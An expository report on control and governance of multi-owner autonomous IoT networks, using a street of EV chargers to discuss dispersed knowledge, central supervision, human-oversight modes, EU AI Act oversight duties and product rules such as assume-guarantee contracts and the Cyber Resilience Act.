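# Control and Governance of Autonomous Internet-of-Things Systems When Knowledge Is Dispersed

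## Networks of autonomous devices and what nobody knows about them

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that contain sensors, software and often motors or switches, and that exchange data over a network and act on it. Examples include car chargers, thermostats, home batteries, delivery drones and warehouse robots. The usual official definition comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ITU's *Overview of the Internet of things* (2012) describes a global infrastructure that interconnects physical and virtual things. It requires only that every device be able to communicate. The abilities to sense the world and act on it are optional, but they cause most of the trouble.

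Many of these devices now act without waiting for approval. They belong to different owners, and they affect one another through the roads, rooms and cables they share, whether or not they exchange messages. Predicting their combined effect would require facts that are scattered across households, firms and machines, including some that nobody has. This makes such networks hard to control and also hard to govern, which is a separate problem.

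### Autonomous devices and systems of systems

An autonomous device chooses its own actions, within the limits of its design, without a person approving each one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study, likewise holds that full autonomy begins where a system both makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. A system that only recommends leaves the last step to a person, but the study warns that this person may come to rubber-stamp the recommendations. It also distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the choice of means, which passes to the machine. For example, an owner may set a charger to have the car full by seven, as cheaply as possible, and leave the charger to work out how. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) divides autonomy into three abilities: choosing among possible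 goals, planning the operations that achieve a goal, and adapting. Few household devices choose among goals.

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy by what a system does rather than by any one method, such as machine learning, so a charger with a clock and a table of prices qualifies. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, describe a progression from devices that follow fixed rules, through devices with a trained model for one task, to networks of software agents built on large language models, which plan, call on tools and delegate work to other agents. That last stage is largely a proposed design, but the basic problem does not depend on it, since twenty timers can produce the same problem.

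Such devices, when they have different owners, often form a system of systems, a network whose parts are complete systems with their own owners and purposes. The systems engineer Mark Maier gave the term its working definition in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), which sets two tests. The parts must be able to do something useful when separated, and their owners must actually run them, at least partly, for the parts' own purposes. The network's size, its complexity and the distance between its parts do not matter. A missile is complicated, but it is not a system of systems because its motor and sensor do not operate independently. An air defence network qualifies if no single authority buys and commands its radars and missile batteries.

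Maier insisted on the tests for a practical reason. Developers who mistake a system of systems for an ordinary system overestimate their control over it, so they neglect the one thing that could help them, an arrangement that secures cooperation where nobody can give orders. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, lists four types of system of systems by the strength of the central authority: directed, where a centre manages the parts; acknowledged, where the parts recognise common objectives but the centre has limited power; collaborative, where the parts coordinate voluntarily; and virtual, where there is no central authority.

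In engineering, control means steering a system's behaviour while it runs by measuring it and acting on it, as a thermostat does for a room. Governance means deciding who may set the rules for a system, who watches it, who may intervene and who answers for it. The two become separate problems as soon as a system has more than one owner. Singh and Chopra's *The Internet of Things and Multiagent Systems* gives a medical example. A health service gathers readings from patients' wearable sensors and delivers medication automatically, while a fitness centre uses the same readings to adjust its exercise machines. Each application has a single locus of control, however widely its sensors are spread, but the whole system has several administrative domains. No feedback loop can settle whether the fitness centre should see the readings at all.

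Singh and Chopra base governance on two ideas, autonomy and accountability. Autonomy, as they apply it to the parties, means that each is free to act as it pleases. Accountability means that others may call on a party to explain what it did. They distinguish accountability from traceability, the technical ability to follow an action back to its source. A patient may hold the health service accountable for a leak of private data even if no one can trace the attacker. The distinction matters for any network with poor records, which includes most networks.

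### The smart warehouse

*Emergent Behavior and Uncertainty in IoT-Enhanced Business Processes* (Pegoraro, Pettinari and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which people, robots, software services and connected devices work together in a warehouse. No master process directs them. Several management systems each manage their own local processes, and the warehouse's daily operations arise from how these processes interact.

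Then a delivery robot arrives from outside. Another company runs it under its own process, and security and privacy restrict what that company may disclose. The delivery robot enters the operating area of a robot that is loading items onto a conveyor belt and stands where it prevents the loading robot from moving as it should. This can happen even when neither robot is faulty, because the delivery robot is following its operator's process and the loading robot's process does not account for visiting robots.

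Pegoraro and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that nobody could have been sure of foreseeing the obstruction. Many of the systems are closed, exposing only a narrow interface while carrying out their own missions. Vendors do not disclose their devices' decision logic, and people walk across the floor and improvise. No central entity has a complete view of all the processes, and Pegoraro and colleagues also argue that in such a setting a complete and consistent view cannot be reconstructed even afterwards. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but the stronger one rests on a constructed scenario, without measurements from a working warehouse. A landlord with strict contracts could presumably obtain much more information than the scenario allows. How much more is one of the points on which proposals for such networks differ.

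The blocked conveyor is a small example of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole network that arises from interaction and appears in no single device's specification. Emergence is not bad in itself, since people connect systems to get something the parts cannot provide alone. Pegoraro and colleagues therefore sort emergent behaviour by whether anyone expected it and whether its effects are good or bad. Engineers worry about behaviour that is both unexpected and bad, which can also develop slowly. They describe "emergent drift", in which automated agents improve efficiency locally and, in doing so, gradually reshape the whole process, creating shortcuts and dependencies that no one planned.

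### A street with twenty chargers

The warehouse is too complex for simple arithmetic, so here is a simpler, invented example. Twenty houses stand on a street. Each has a car and a charger that draws 7 kilowatts (kW), and the cable that feeds the street has 100 kW to spare. Each car needs 21 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which takes three hours at 7 kW. A cheap tariff starts at midnight, and every owner has set the charger to wait for it. One car must leave at 3 a.m., and the others stay until morning.

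At midnight all twenty chargers start, each following its instructions exactly. Together they draw 20 × 7 = 140 kW, which is 40 kW more than the cable's spare capacity.

The cable is big enough. The cars need 420 kWh between them, which it could deliver at 100 kW in a little over four hours. Fourteen chargers together draw 98 kW, so if fourteen cars charge from midnight to three and the other six from three to six, every car is full by six and the cable is never overloaded. The early car has to be among the first fourteen, because it needs all three hours from midnight. Cutting all twenty chargers to 5 kW would also protect the cable, but the early car would leave with 15 kWh, 6 short of what it needs. To find the plan that works, someone has to know both the cable's limit and when the early car leaves.

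The street meets Maier's two tests for a system of systems, because each charger is useful without its neighbours and each owner runs one for private reasons. It counts as "virtual" in the IEEE's list, since the network company has authority over the cable but none over the chargers. A device that lowers the chargers' power when the load rises would be a form of control. Governance covers whether the company may install such a device, whether a household may override it, and who compensates a driver who sets off at three with a half-empty battery.

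The overload also shows that emergent behaviour can arise without devices communicating with one another. The chargers share only a price signal and a cable. The overload is emergent on the wider definition because no charger's manual describes it and no charger could cause it alone. On a stricter definition, the term would apply only to behaviour of a wholly new kind, and the 140 kW load would be merely the sum of the individual loads.

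### Three kinds of missing knowledge

First, the people concerned that night lack facts that others have. The network company knows the cable's limit but not that a household must leave at 3 a.m., and the household doesn't know the limit. In principle, combining these facts is enough to produce the schedule of fourteen and six. This may still fail in practice, because a firm can have commercial reasons to withhold what it knows and a household may not want to reveal when its driveway will be empty.

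Other knowledge is missing because nobody has modelled an interaction. Suppose every charger has a protective rule that pauses it when the voltage at its socket falls too low and restarts it five minutes later. Each manufacturer has tested the rule on one charger, where it works well. On the street, twenty chargers start, the voltage falls, and all twenty pause. The voltage recovers, all twenty restart five minutes later, and the street's load swings between 140 kW and zero for the rest of the night. Even if someone collected all twenty manuals and the cable's data sheet, none of them would describe this behaviour. Somebody has to build a model or run an experiment to discover it.

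Finally, there are events that nobody has imagined, so any example has to come from hindsight. At eleven one night, a fire on the hill leads to an evacuation order, and twenty households on the street need their cars at once, four hours before the earliest departure anyone had planned and an hour before any charger is due to start. None of the parties had thought of this possibility, so meeting the week before to share everything they knew would have left them no better prepared.

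Pooling therefore fixes only the first of the three gaps. Reed and colleagues make a similar division in their work on law. They argue that a regulated firm using an AI system may be unaware of its risks because suppliers keep what they know to themselves, because a supplier has not noticed the risk it created, or because the risk comes from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appears only in use. They write about AI in finance, data protection and online platforms, so their reasoning agrees with this division but adds no new evidence about chargers. Pegoraro and colleagues use a single phrase, "unknown unknowns", for missing sensors, unrecorded human workarounds and interactions between devices. The phrase is too broad, because an extra sensor can reveal a workaround and a simulation can reveal an interaction, but neither will reveal an event that nobody thought to look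 for or simulate.

### Who knows what, in symbols

Computer scientists have a notation for stating exactly what a group knows. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) write K_i p for "agent i knows p", where an agent may be a person or a processor and p is some statement. What an agent knows at a given time depends only on its own history, which consists of the information it started with and the events it has observed since. An agent can know only true statements, which is written K_i p ⊃ p, where ⊃ means "implies", so a household that is sure the limit is 200 kW when it is not has a false belief rather than knowledge.

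"Group G knows p" can mean several things. The table lists the main meanings and applies them to two statements at eleven in the evening, where G is the twenty households and the network company.

| Notation | Meaning | "Tonight's settings add up to more than the cable can spare" | "The cheap tariff starts at midnight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_G p (distributed knowledge) | Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know p | Yes | Yes |
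| S_G p | At least one member knows p | No | Yes |
| E_G p | Every member knows p | No | Yes |
| C_G p (common knowledge) | Everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end | No | As good as |

Each row implies the ones above it. The street has only distributed knowledge of the coming overload, because the company knows the limit and each household knows its own setting, but nobody knows the sum. The company and any fifteen households could discover the overload by pooling what they know, since fifteen chargers alone draw 105 kW. With only fourteen households, the total would be 98 kW, and they could not tell whether an overload was coming.

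The last two rows differ, although they look alike. Halpern and Moses explain the difference with a puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud, each of whom can see every forehead but her own. Suppose exactly two of them, Alice and Bob, are muddy. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because if her own forehead is clean, he sees only clean faces. When the father announces to all the children together that someone is muddy, he tells them nothing they didn't already know, but his announcement lets Alice and Bob work out that they are muddy. If he then asks whether anyone can prove that her own forehead is muddy, both must say no. Bob's "no" shows Alice that he sees a muddy face, which must be hers because she can see that the others are clean, and Bob reasons in the same way. They could not have worked this out if the father had told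 each child secretly.

If the company writes privately to each household on the street about the 100 kW limit, everyone knows it, but no household can count on the others knowing it, and one that postpones its charging may do so for nothing. A public notice gives households more reason to expect that their neighbours know the limit too. Halpern and Moses prove that full common knowledge is strictly unattainable in practical systems, though a group may often safely behave as if it had it. The tariff, the best-known fact on the street, comes close because every customer has the same published prices, but it also sets off all the chargers together.

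Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to somebody's actual knowledge "fact discovery", and the step to common knowledge "fact publication". Their example of discovery is detecting a deadlock, in which several computer processes each wait for another and none can continue. The system as a whole has the information from the start, and a detection program brings it to one place. Some facts, however, stop being true when they are shared. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) gives the example of statements of the form "p is true and Anne does not know it". Bill may know this, so that he and Anne have distributed knowledge of it, but if he tells her, it stops being true. A cable limit can still be shared, but a meeting cannot always make everything a group knows between its members known to all of them.

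Under this definition, a group also has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. If the nightly swing between 140 kW and nothing follows from the manuals and the cable data, the street has distributed knowledge of it even though nobody has done the calculation. If nobody has measured how the voltage falls under load, the street lacks even distributed knowledge of the swing. The formal notion fits scattered facts well but overstates what the parties know about interactions. It does not cover events nobody has imagined, because the logic starts from a list of statements that somebody has already drawn up.

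### Risk, uncertainty and unpredictability

Different kinds of ignorance about the future also call for different precautions. Risk, in the narrow sense, has known odds. Suppose that on an ordinary night each of the twenty cars has a 60 per cent chance of being plugged in, independently of the rest. On average twelve cars charge and draw 84 kW, well within the limit. But the chance that fifteen or more are plugged in, which is enough to overload the cable, is about 12.5 per cent, or one night in eight. The network company can weigh that risk against the price of a thicker cable. The calculation assumes that the cars are plugged in independently, so it is very unreliable on the eve of a public holiday, when everybody plans to drive somewhere.

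Uncertainty in the narrow sense means that people cannot calculate the odds. The firm that makes most of the street's chargers may change their default settings next year, or the supplier may move the cheap hours. People can list and debate these possibilities, but they have no series of comparable years from which to estimate how often such changes happen. It makes sense to allow a margin of safety, because any precise probability would be made up.

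A system can be unpredictable even when its rules are fully known and chance plays no part. Under the protective rule, if all twenty chargers react to the low voltage at the same instant, they all pause and the street's voltage begins to swing. If six react a few thousandths of a second sooner, only those six pause, the voltage recovers, and the other fourteen go on charging until three. The same rule can lead to a bad night or a fairly orderly one, depending on timings that nobody records. *System Design in the Era of IoT* argues that no one can guarantee at design time that even critical systems in these networks are free of flaws, and that designers have to move from establishing correctness in advance to building systems that maintain it by adapting as they run.

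There are five main proposals for dealing with these problems. Central supervision would give one operator the information and authority to act, so the network company would collect the settings and departure times and draw up the charging schedule itself. Rules for each device and its connections would address the problems during manufacture, before any charger is installed. Limits enforced during operation would rely on run-time monitors, which are simple, trusted programs that watch a device and override it before it exceeds a limit on power, speed or area, whatever the cause. Self-governance would leave households, or software agents acting for them, to agree on who charges when and to enforce the agreement. Because some surprises will still occur, liability with revisable rules would hold someone responsible for the damage and use the investigation's findings to revise the rules.

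## Central supervision by operators who collect the information

The most direct remedy for the street's overloaded cable is to tell one operator the cable's limit and the twenty charging plans, and to give that operator the authority to act on them. Halpern and Moses call gathering the knowledge in this way fact discovery; here the operator can also issue commands.

### The case for one informed supervisor

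A supervisor can see conflicts that appear in neither party's records. In the warehouse, the delivery company's system shows a robot that has arrived and is waiting, while the loading robot's system shows only an obstacle. A supervisor who follows both robots on one floor plan can see that the delivery robot is in the way and send it back two metres. Neither company has to change its software. Air traffic controllers similarly keep the aircraft of rival airlines apart.

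Some conflicts remain even when everyone can see them, because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Suppose fifteen of the households, instead of one, need their cars at 3 a.m. They need 15 × 21 = 315 kWh, but the cable can deliver only 300 kWh by then. One car can leave 15 kWh short, which is roughly 80 kilometres of driving, or each of the fifteen can leave 1 kWh short. Spreading the shortage is probably better, unless one driver barely has enough for the trip as it is. A supervisor can compare the drivers' needs, which a charger with data on only its own car cannot do.

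A supervisor can also answer for the result. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. It combines a person's understanding of how a system decides, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that others can trace to a person. They argue that once people give up control entirely, responsibility becomes too blurred to assign. On the unsupervised street, for example, every owner and manufacturer can truthfully claim that their own charger worked as intended, whereas an operator who held the data and the controls could not use that excuse. But Liu and Xu acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, and naming a responsible person achieves little if that person could not have changed what happened.

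### From meter readings to commands

Central supervision is a repeating cycle that begins with telemetry, the measurements that devices send to the operator at regular intervals. A charger might report every ten seconds whether a car is plugged in and how much power it is drawing. Some messages arrive late or not at all, and meters give conflicting readings.

State estimation turns these imperfect readings into a best estimate of what the system is doing. The usual method is weighted least squares. Each reading z_i has a standard error σ_i, the typical size of that meter's errors. The operator picks the value x that minimizes the sum of (z_i − x)²/σ_i², which gives more weight to precise meters.

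Suppose two meters read the chargers' combined load. One shows 96 kW with a standard error of 2 kW, and the other shows 102 kW with a standard error of 4 kW. The operator minimises

(96 − x)²/4 + (102 − x)²/16

and the minimum lies at

x = (96/4 + 102/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 30.375 ÷ 0.3125 = 97.2 kW.

A plain average would give 99 kW. The weighted estimate is closer to the first meter's reading because that meter has half the standard error and so four times the weight. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 1/√0.3125, or about 1.8 kW, slightly lower than that of either meter alone. This holds only if the meters' errors are independent and neither meter reads consistently high or low. The principle is the same for a whole grid, except that x becomes a long list of voltages and a model of the network predicts what each meter should read for a given list.

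Knowing the equipment makes the estimate more precise. If every charger is either off or drawing 7 kW, the true load must be a multiple of 7 kW. Fourteen chargers draw 98 kW, which fits the estimate well. Thirteen would draw 91 kW and fifteen 105 kW, both more than three standard errors from the estimate. Although neither meter counts chargers, the operator can be fairly confident that fourteen are running.

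The operator can use the same method to detect a faulty meter. The two readings differ by 6 kW, and meters of this quality typically differ by about √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 kW, so the gap does not suggest a fault. If the second meter had shown 120 kW, the gap would have been more than five times the typical difference, and the operator should have suspected a fault instead of averaging the readings. The operator would need a third meter to tell which of the two was broken.

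Errors at this stage matter because they change the inputs to later decisions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes this effect in the case of a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software then pulled the car over when it should have stayed where it was.

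The operator can feed the estimate into a digital twin, a simulation of the real system that is kept up to date with incoming telemetry. The operator can then try out a command on the twin before sending it. A growing gap between the twin's predictions and the meter readings also warns the operator that something in the real system has changed. On the street, a twin that included the chargers' protective rule and a realistic model of the cable would show the nightly swing in load before any real charger caused it. It would not warn of the evacuation, because nobody would have thought to simulate that.

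In the next step, dispatch, the operator's software sends each device an instruction, such as a starting time or a maximum power, and uses the following round of telemetry to check that the device has followed it. The software passes cases it cannot settle to a person, which engineers call escalation. Typical triggers are a device that does not follow its instructions, a twin that no longer matches the meters, or a set of demands that no schedule can meet, such as the fifteen early departures.

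### The charger street with a central scheduler

To schedule charging on the street, the network company needs to know the cable's spare capacity for each hour of the night. It also needs to know whether each car is plugged in, how much energy it requires, when it must leave and how much power its charger can draw. Finally, the company needs permission to delay charging, which households might grant in return for a lower tariff.

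The schedule can run no more than fourteen chargers at once and must give each car its three hours of charging before the car leaves. A simple method is to give the earliest slots to the cars that leave first. The car leaving at 3 a.m. charges from midnight until 3 a.m., and the other nineteen can use any remaining slots.

Charging fourteen cars and then six satisfies both conditions, but the peak load is only 2 kW below the limit, and the operator's estimate of the load has a standard error of 1.8 kW. A better plan charges ten cars from midnight to three, including the early driver's, and the other ten from three to six. The load never exceeds 70 kW, every car is full by six, and the early driver leaves with the full 21 kWh.

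The more cautious plan leaves four fewer cars full at three o'clock than fourteen-and-six does, which would matter if any of those households had to leave unexpectedly at half past. No calculation can decide how much a safer cable is worth compared with having four more cars ready, so the company has to set a policy, and households may dispute it.

The schedule also depends on households reporting their departure times honestly, but they have a reason to claim an early departure if it earns them priority. The operator can check these claims against when cars actually leave, but this requires closer monitoring of people's driveways. In larger systems, operators may also have too little time to act, and central control rooms did not prevent the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

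### How much the person does

A supervisor may be a program, a person or both. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four ways to divide the work between the two in critical infrastructure that uses embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots, drones and vehicles.

| Mode | What the person does | Work that Sharma and Pursiainen assign to it |
|---|---|---|
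| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; safeguards are part of the design | Routine operation and instant stabilisation, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
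| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises, unexpected events and disaster recovery |

One system can use all four. On the street, software could cut the chargers' power as soon as the voltage fell. An operator could watch the schedule on an ordinary night. After a fault, the operator could approve each stage of switching the chargers back on, so that all twenty did not start at once. If the hill caught fire, a manager would decide whether charging the cars should take priority over everything else on the cable.

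Liu and Xu disagree with Sharma and Pursiainen about who should control dangerous tasks. Liu and Xu base the machine's authority on risk, giving it full autonomy in routine tasks but only a supporting role in high-risk ones, where a person makes the final decision. Sharma and Pursiainen also consider speed, and leave the prevention of cascading electrical failures to automation because people are physically too slow. Their argument is better for the grid, where human approval would come too late. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a decision can wait a few minutes and a mistake would be hard to reverse.

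The four modes are harder to apply than the table suggests. Sharma and Pursiainen built their scheme from earlier literature and technical standards and did not test it on a working system. They put people in charge of crises because AI trained on past data handles novel situations badly, but the same AI may have to recognise that a situation is novel before anyone knows to take over. Preset thresholds help only if the crisis affects something the system measures. Stress also narrows the attention of the people who take over and makes them less tolerant of complexity.

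Overload is another difficulty. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a steady stream of alerts can slow operators down or lead them to misread critical information, and they recommend systems that filter alerts and rank them by importance. Because the filter determines what operators see, it needs as much testing as the software they supervise. Filtering cannot help when many urgent requests are all genuine, as happened when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco.

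### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of some of these systems, those it classes as high-risk, although the requirement does not yet apply. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the firms that put such systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers may build the measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

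The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires human approval of individual actions only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

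The safe-state requirement is hard to meet because stopping a system can also cause harm. Stopping all twenty chargers protects the cable but leaves the early driver without a usable car. For a hospital's power supply or a vehicle in a tunnel, stopping may be the most dangerous option.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A model already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and manufacturers may keep selling new units of it. Systems intended for public authorities must still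 comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could last a long time in infrastructure, where operators keep equipment for decades.

Article 14 will apply to fewer connected devices than its wording suggests. Within critical infrastructure, it covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", an operator the state has designated as essential. A household's charger therefore falls outside this category. The network company's scheduler might qualify if the company is a critical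 entity and the scheduler's purpose is to protect the cable, but probably not if it only lowers bills.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow or AI that forecasts electricity demand. Its examples for grids are hard to reconcile. It treats software that detects anomalies to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown as high-risk, but not software that detects anomalies for an operator to check, because the latter merely enriches the operator's decision. The same is true of the high-risk example. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reads the draft guidelines as holding that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so the operator's presence cannot explain the difference.

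The European Parliament and Council removed machinery, including warehouse robots, from the direct scope of Article 14 and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. When the Commission updates the aviation rules that govern drones, it must take the Act's requirements into account. From August 2028, Article 14 can apply directly to a connected medical device if AI serves as its safety component and the device needs an outside safety assessment.

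Even where the duty applies, it guarantees only that someone can intervene. Johannes Walter, a researcher at Germany's ZEW economic research institute, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. He argues that people do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how it reached them.

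### Privacy, secrecy and the single point of failure

Central supervision requires people to hand over information that they may have good reasons to keep private. A burglar could use a list of departure times to learn which houses will be empty. Supervisors can reply that they need much less information than critics fear. Under the ten-and-ten plan, if every car needs the same three hours, the scheduler only has to know which cars must be full by three. Nineteen households can answer no and reveal nothing else about their plans. Yang and colleagues note that the principle of data minimisation, which means collecting only what a task requires, applies to such telemetry much as it does to other data. This principle conflicts with answerability, though, because if the operator deletes the night's readings at dawn, an investigator has little left to show why a car was not charged.

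Companies object for commercial reasons. The delivery firm does not want the warehouse, or a competitor that also uses it, to learn how its robots choose their routes. The supervisor's best reply to this objection is to ask how the robots behave, not why. To prevent the obstruction, the warehouse needs the robot's position, its path for the next few metres and a way to stop it. A digital twin needs more information because it has to predict how the robot will react. A manufacturer could supply a sealed simulation that others can run without reading the code, but they would have to trust the manufacturer that it is accurate.

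The EU's AI Act, as amended, obliges suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the system's provider. This helps along a supply chain but does much less for the warehouse, because the delivery firm supplies no part of the loading robot and the two machines only share a floor.

The most serious objection to central supervision is that a failure at the centre can disable every device. If the scheduler crashes at five to midnight, twenty chargers may be left without instructions. Supervisors can keep a backup centre and give each charger a default rate to use when it receives no instructions. At 4.5 kW each, for instance, the chargers would draw 90 kW, which the cable can safely carry. Nineteen cars would be full before five, while the early driver would leave with 13.5 kWh instead of 21, a tolerable shortfall for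 a rare failure.

An attack on the centre is harder to withstand than a loss of contact with it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that intruders can corrupt an AI system's data, or plant a hidden trigger that has no effect until they use it. A default that takes effect only when the centre stops sending commands would not stop an intruder who keeps the centre running and orders all twenty chargers to start. Preventing that would require a limit that no command from the centre could override, and it would have to be built into the chargers or the cable itself.

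## Rules for each device and for its connections

Regulators can also set rules for the products that people connect to the network, rather than for the network itself. They can require every charger, wherever it is installed, to reject dangerous commands, accept security updates and start at a slightly different time from nearby chargers.

### What a regulator can test before sale

The best argument for product rules is that they give a regulator few things to test. If shops sell 200 models of connected household device, a laboratory can test each one. It might also manage the 19,900 possible pairs, but there are over 1.3 million possible groups of three, and a home may contain ten devices with settings that no laboratory has tried. Most of the networks that a product will join do not exist when it goes on sale.

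The regulator also needs very little information. An engineer can check that a charger draws no more than 7 kW by testing one with a meter. She doesn't need to know anybody's departure time, so the privacy objection to central supervision does not apply. A rule built into the product can also keep working when the central system is unavailable. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which apply to private chargers in Great Britain, require a charger to remain able to charge a car if it loses its network connection.

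Product rules also specify who must act when an appliance does not comply. The UK Government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, which would replace the 2021 rules, would require a manufacturer or importer to correct, withdraw or recall any appliance that it has reason to believe does not comply with the new rules, and a single recall can cover appliances on thousands of streets.

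Testing products one at a time is weak because it relies on a model of what can go wrong. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes this problem for automated cars. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in components. ISO 21448, a later standard, adds the limits of sensors and software and foreseeable misuse by drivers, and has developers search for conditions that expose those limits. Burton and McDermid argue that some of these conditions will inevitably remain unknown in a complex system. They call a failure that comes from interactions a "systemic failure". The street's overload is an example, even though every charger would pass a component test.

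### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can reason about a whole system from its parts by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each part. Each contract states an assumption A about the part's surroundings and a guarantee G about the part's behaviour. The maker promises G only as long as A holds.

The charger and the cable on the street could have these contracts:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
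|---|---|---|
| Charger | A₁: the voltage at the socket stays above 216 volts | G₁: the charger draws at most 7 kW and delivers 21 kWh within three hours of starting |
| Cable | A₂: the chargers together draw at most 100 kW | G₂: the voltage stays above 216 volts at every socket |

To combine them, an engineer looks for an assumption A about the rest of the world that makes both of these statements true:

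A and G₂ ⇒ A₁

A and G₁ ⇒ A₂

If she finds one, the combined system has its own contract, which guarantees G₁ and G₂ as long as A holds. The first statement is easy here because the cable's guarantee is exactly what the charger's maker assumes. The second depends on how many chargers are running, so A has to include the condition that no more than fourteen run at once. A also has to include some facts about the rest of the grid, such as a normal voltage at the substation.

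The argument works only if the engineer can advance it step by step through time. Otherwise it is circular, because the charger's guarantee depends on the voltage, the voltage depends on the load, and the load depends on the charger's guarantee. Before midnight the chargers are off and the voltage is normal. If the voltage has been adequate up to now, each of the fourteen chargers will draw no more than 7 kW for the next moment, so the load will stay at or below 98 kW and the cable will keep the voltage adequate for that moment too. This requires each guarantee to hold slightly longer than the assumption behind it. Without that margin, both parts could fail together and each maker could blame the other.

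Now suppose that fourteen households on the street have chargers and a fifteenth buys one that has passed every test. At midnight all fifteen chargers start, and together they exceed the cable's limit, although each keeps to the 7 kW its maker promised. The network company's assumption about the cable's load has failed, so it no longer guarantees the voltage. If the voltage drops below 216 volts, the charger makers' assumption fails as well, and they no longer guarantee a full car. Drivers may wake to half-charged batteries although nobody has broken a contract.

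Contracts show exactly which information is missing but do not supply it. No charger measures how many others are running, so no device on the street would detect that the assumption had failed. Somebody could install a meter on the cable or keep a register of chargers, but that means collecting information about the street, which product rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

Contracts also cover only what their drafters thought to write down. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Neither contract in the table includes a rule against chargers all restarting together after a voltage drop, so an engineer could combine the two correctly and still miss the nightly swing.

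### Security duties, declared traffic and connection rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of the current product rules. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, and it aims to have firms design, develop and maintain them with appropriate cybersecurity. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess each product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

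Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). They must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through the online tool described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report follows, which for an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

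Until then, companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary schemes (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Mandatory reporting should bring some scattered facts together. If an intruder takes over one brand of charger, each owner may notice only that a car didn't charge, while the manufacturer can see the pattern and now has to report it. But the Act concerns security, so manufacturers don't have to report it when twenty secure chargers overload a cable at midnight, because that isn't a security incident.

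The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has developed a format called the Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) for limiting which other computers a device can reach. For example, when a charger joins a home network, it supplies a web address where its maker keeps a file listing the connections the charger needs, such as the maker's server and a clock service. Software on the home network fetches the file and turns it into rules that the router uses to block any other traffic to or from the charger.

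*Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Trautman, Hussein and colleagues, 2020) describes a MUD file as a formal statement of a device's intended purpose, which makes it possible to restrict and verify the device's network behaviour. The paper also discusses Mirai, malicious software that in 2016 took over cameras and routers and used them to flood other computers with traffic. A router that enforced a camera's MUD file would have blocked most of that camera's part in the attack, because the victims would not have been on the file's list of permitted connections.

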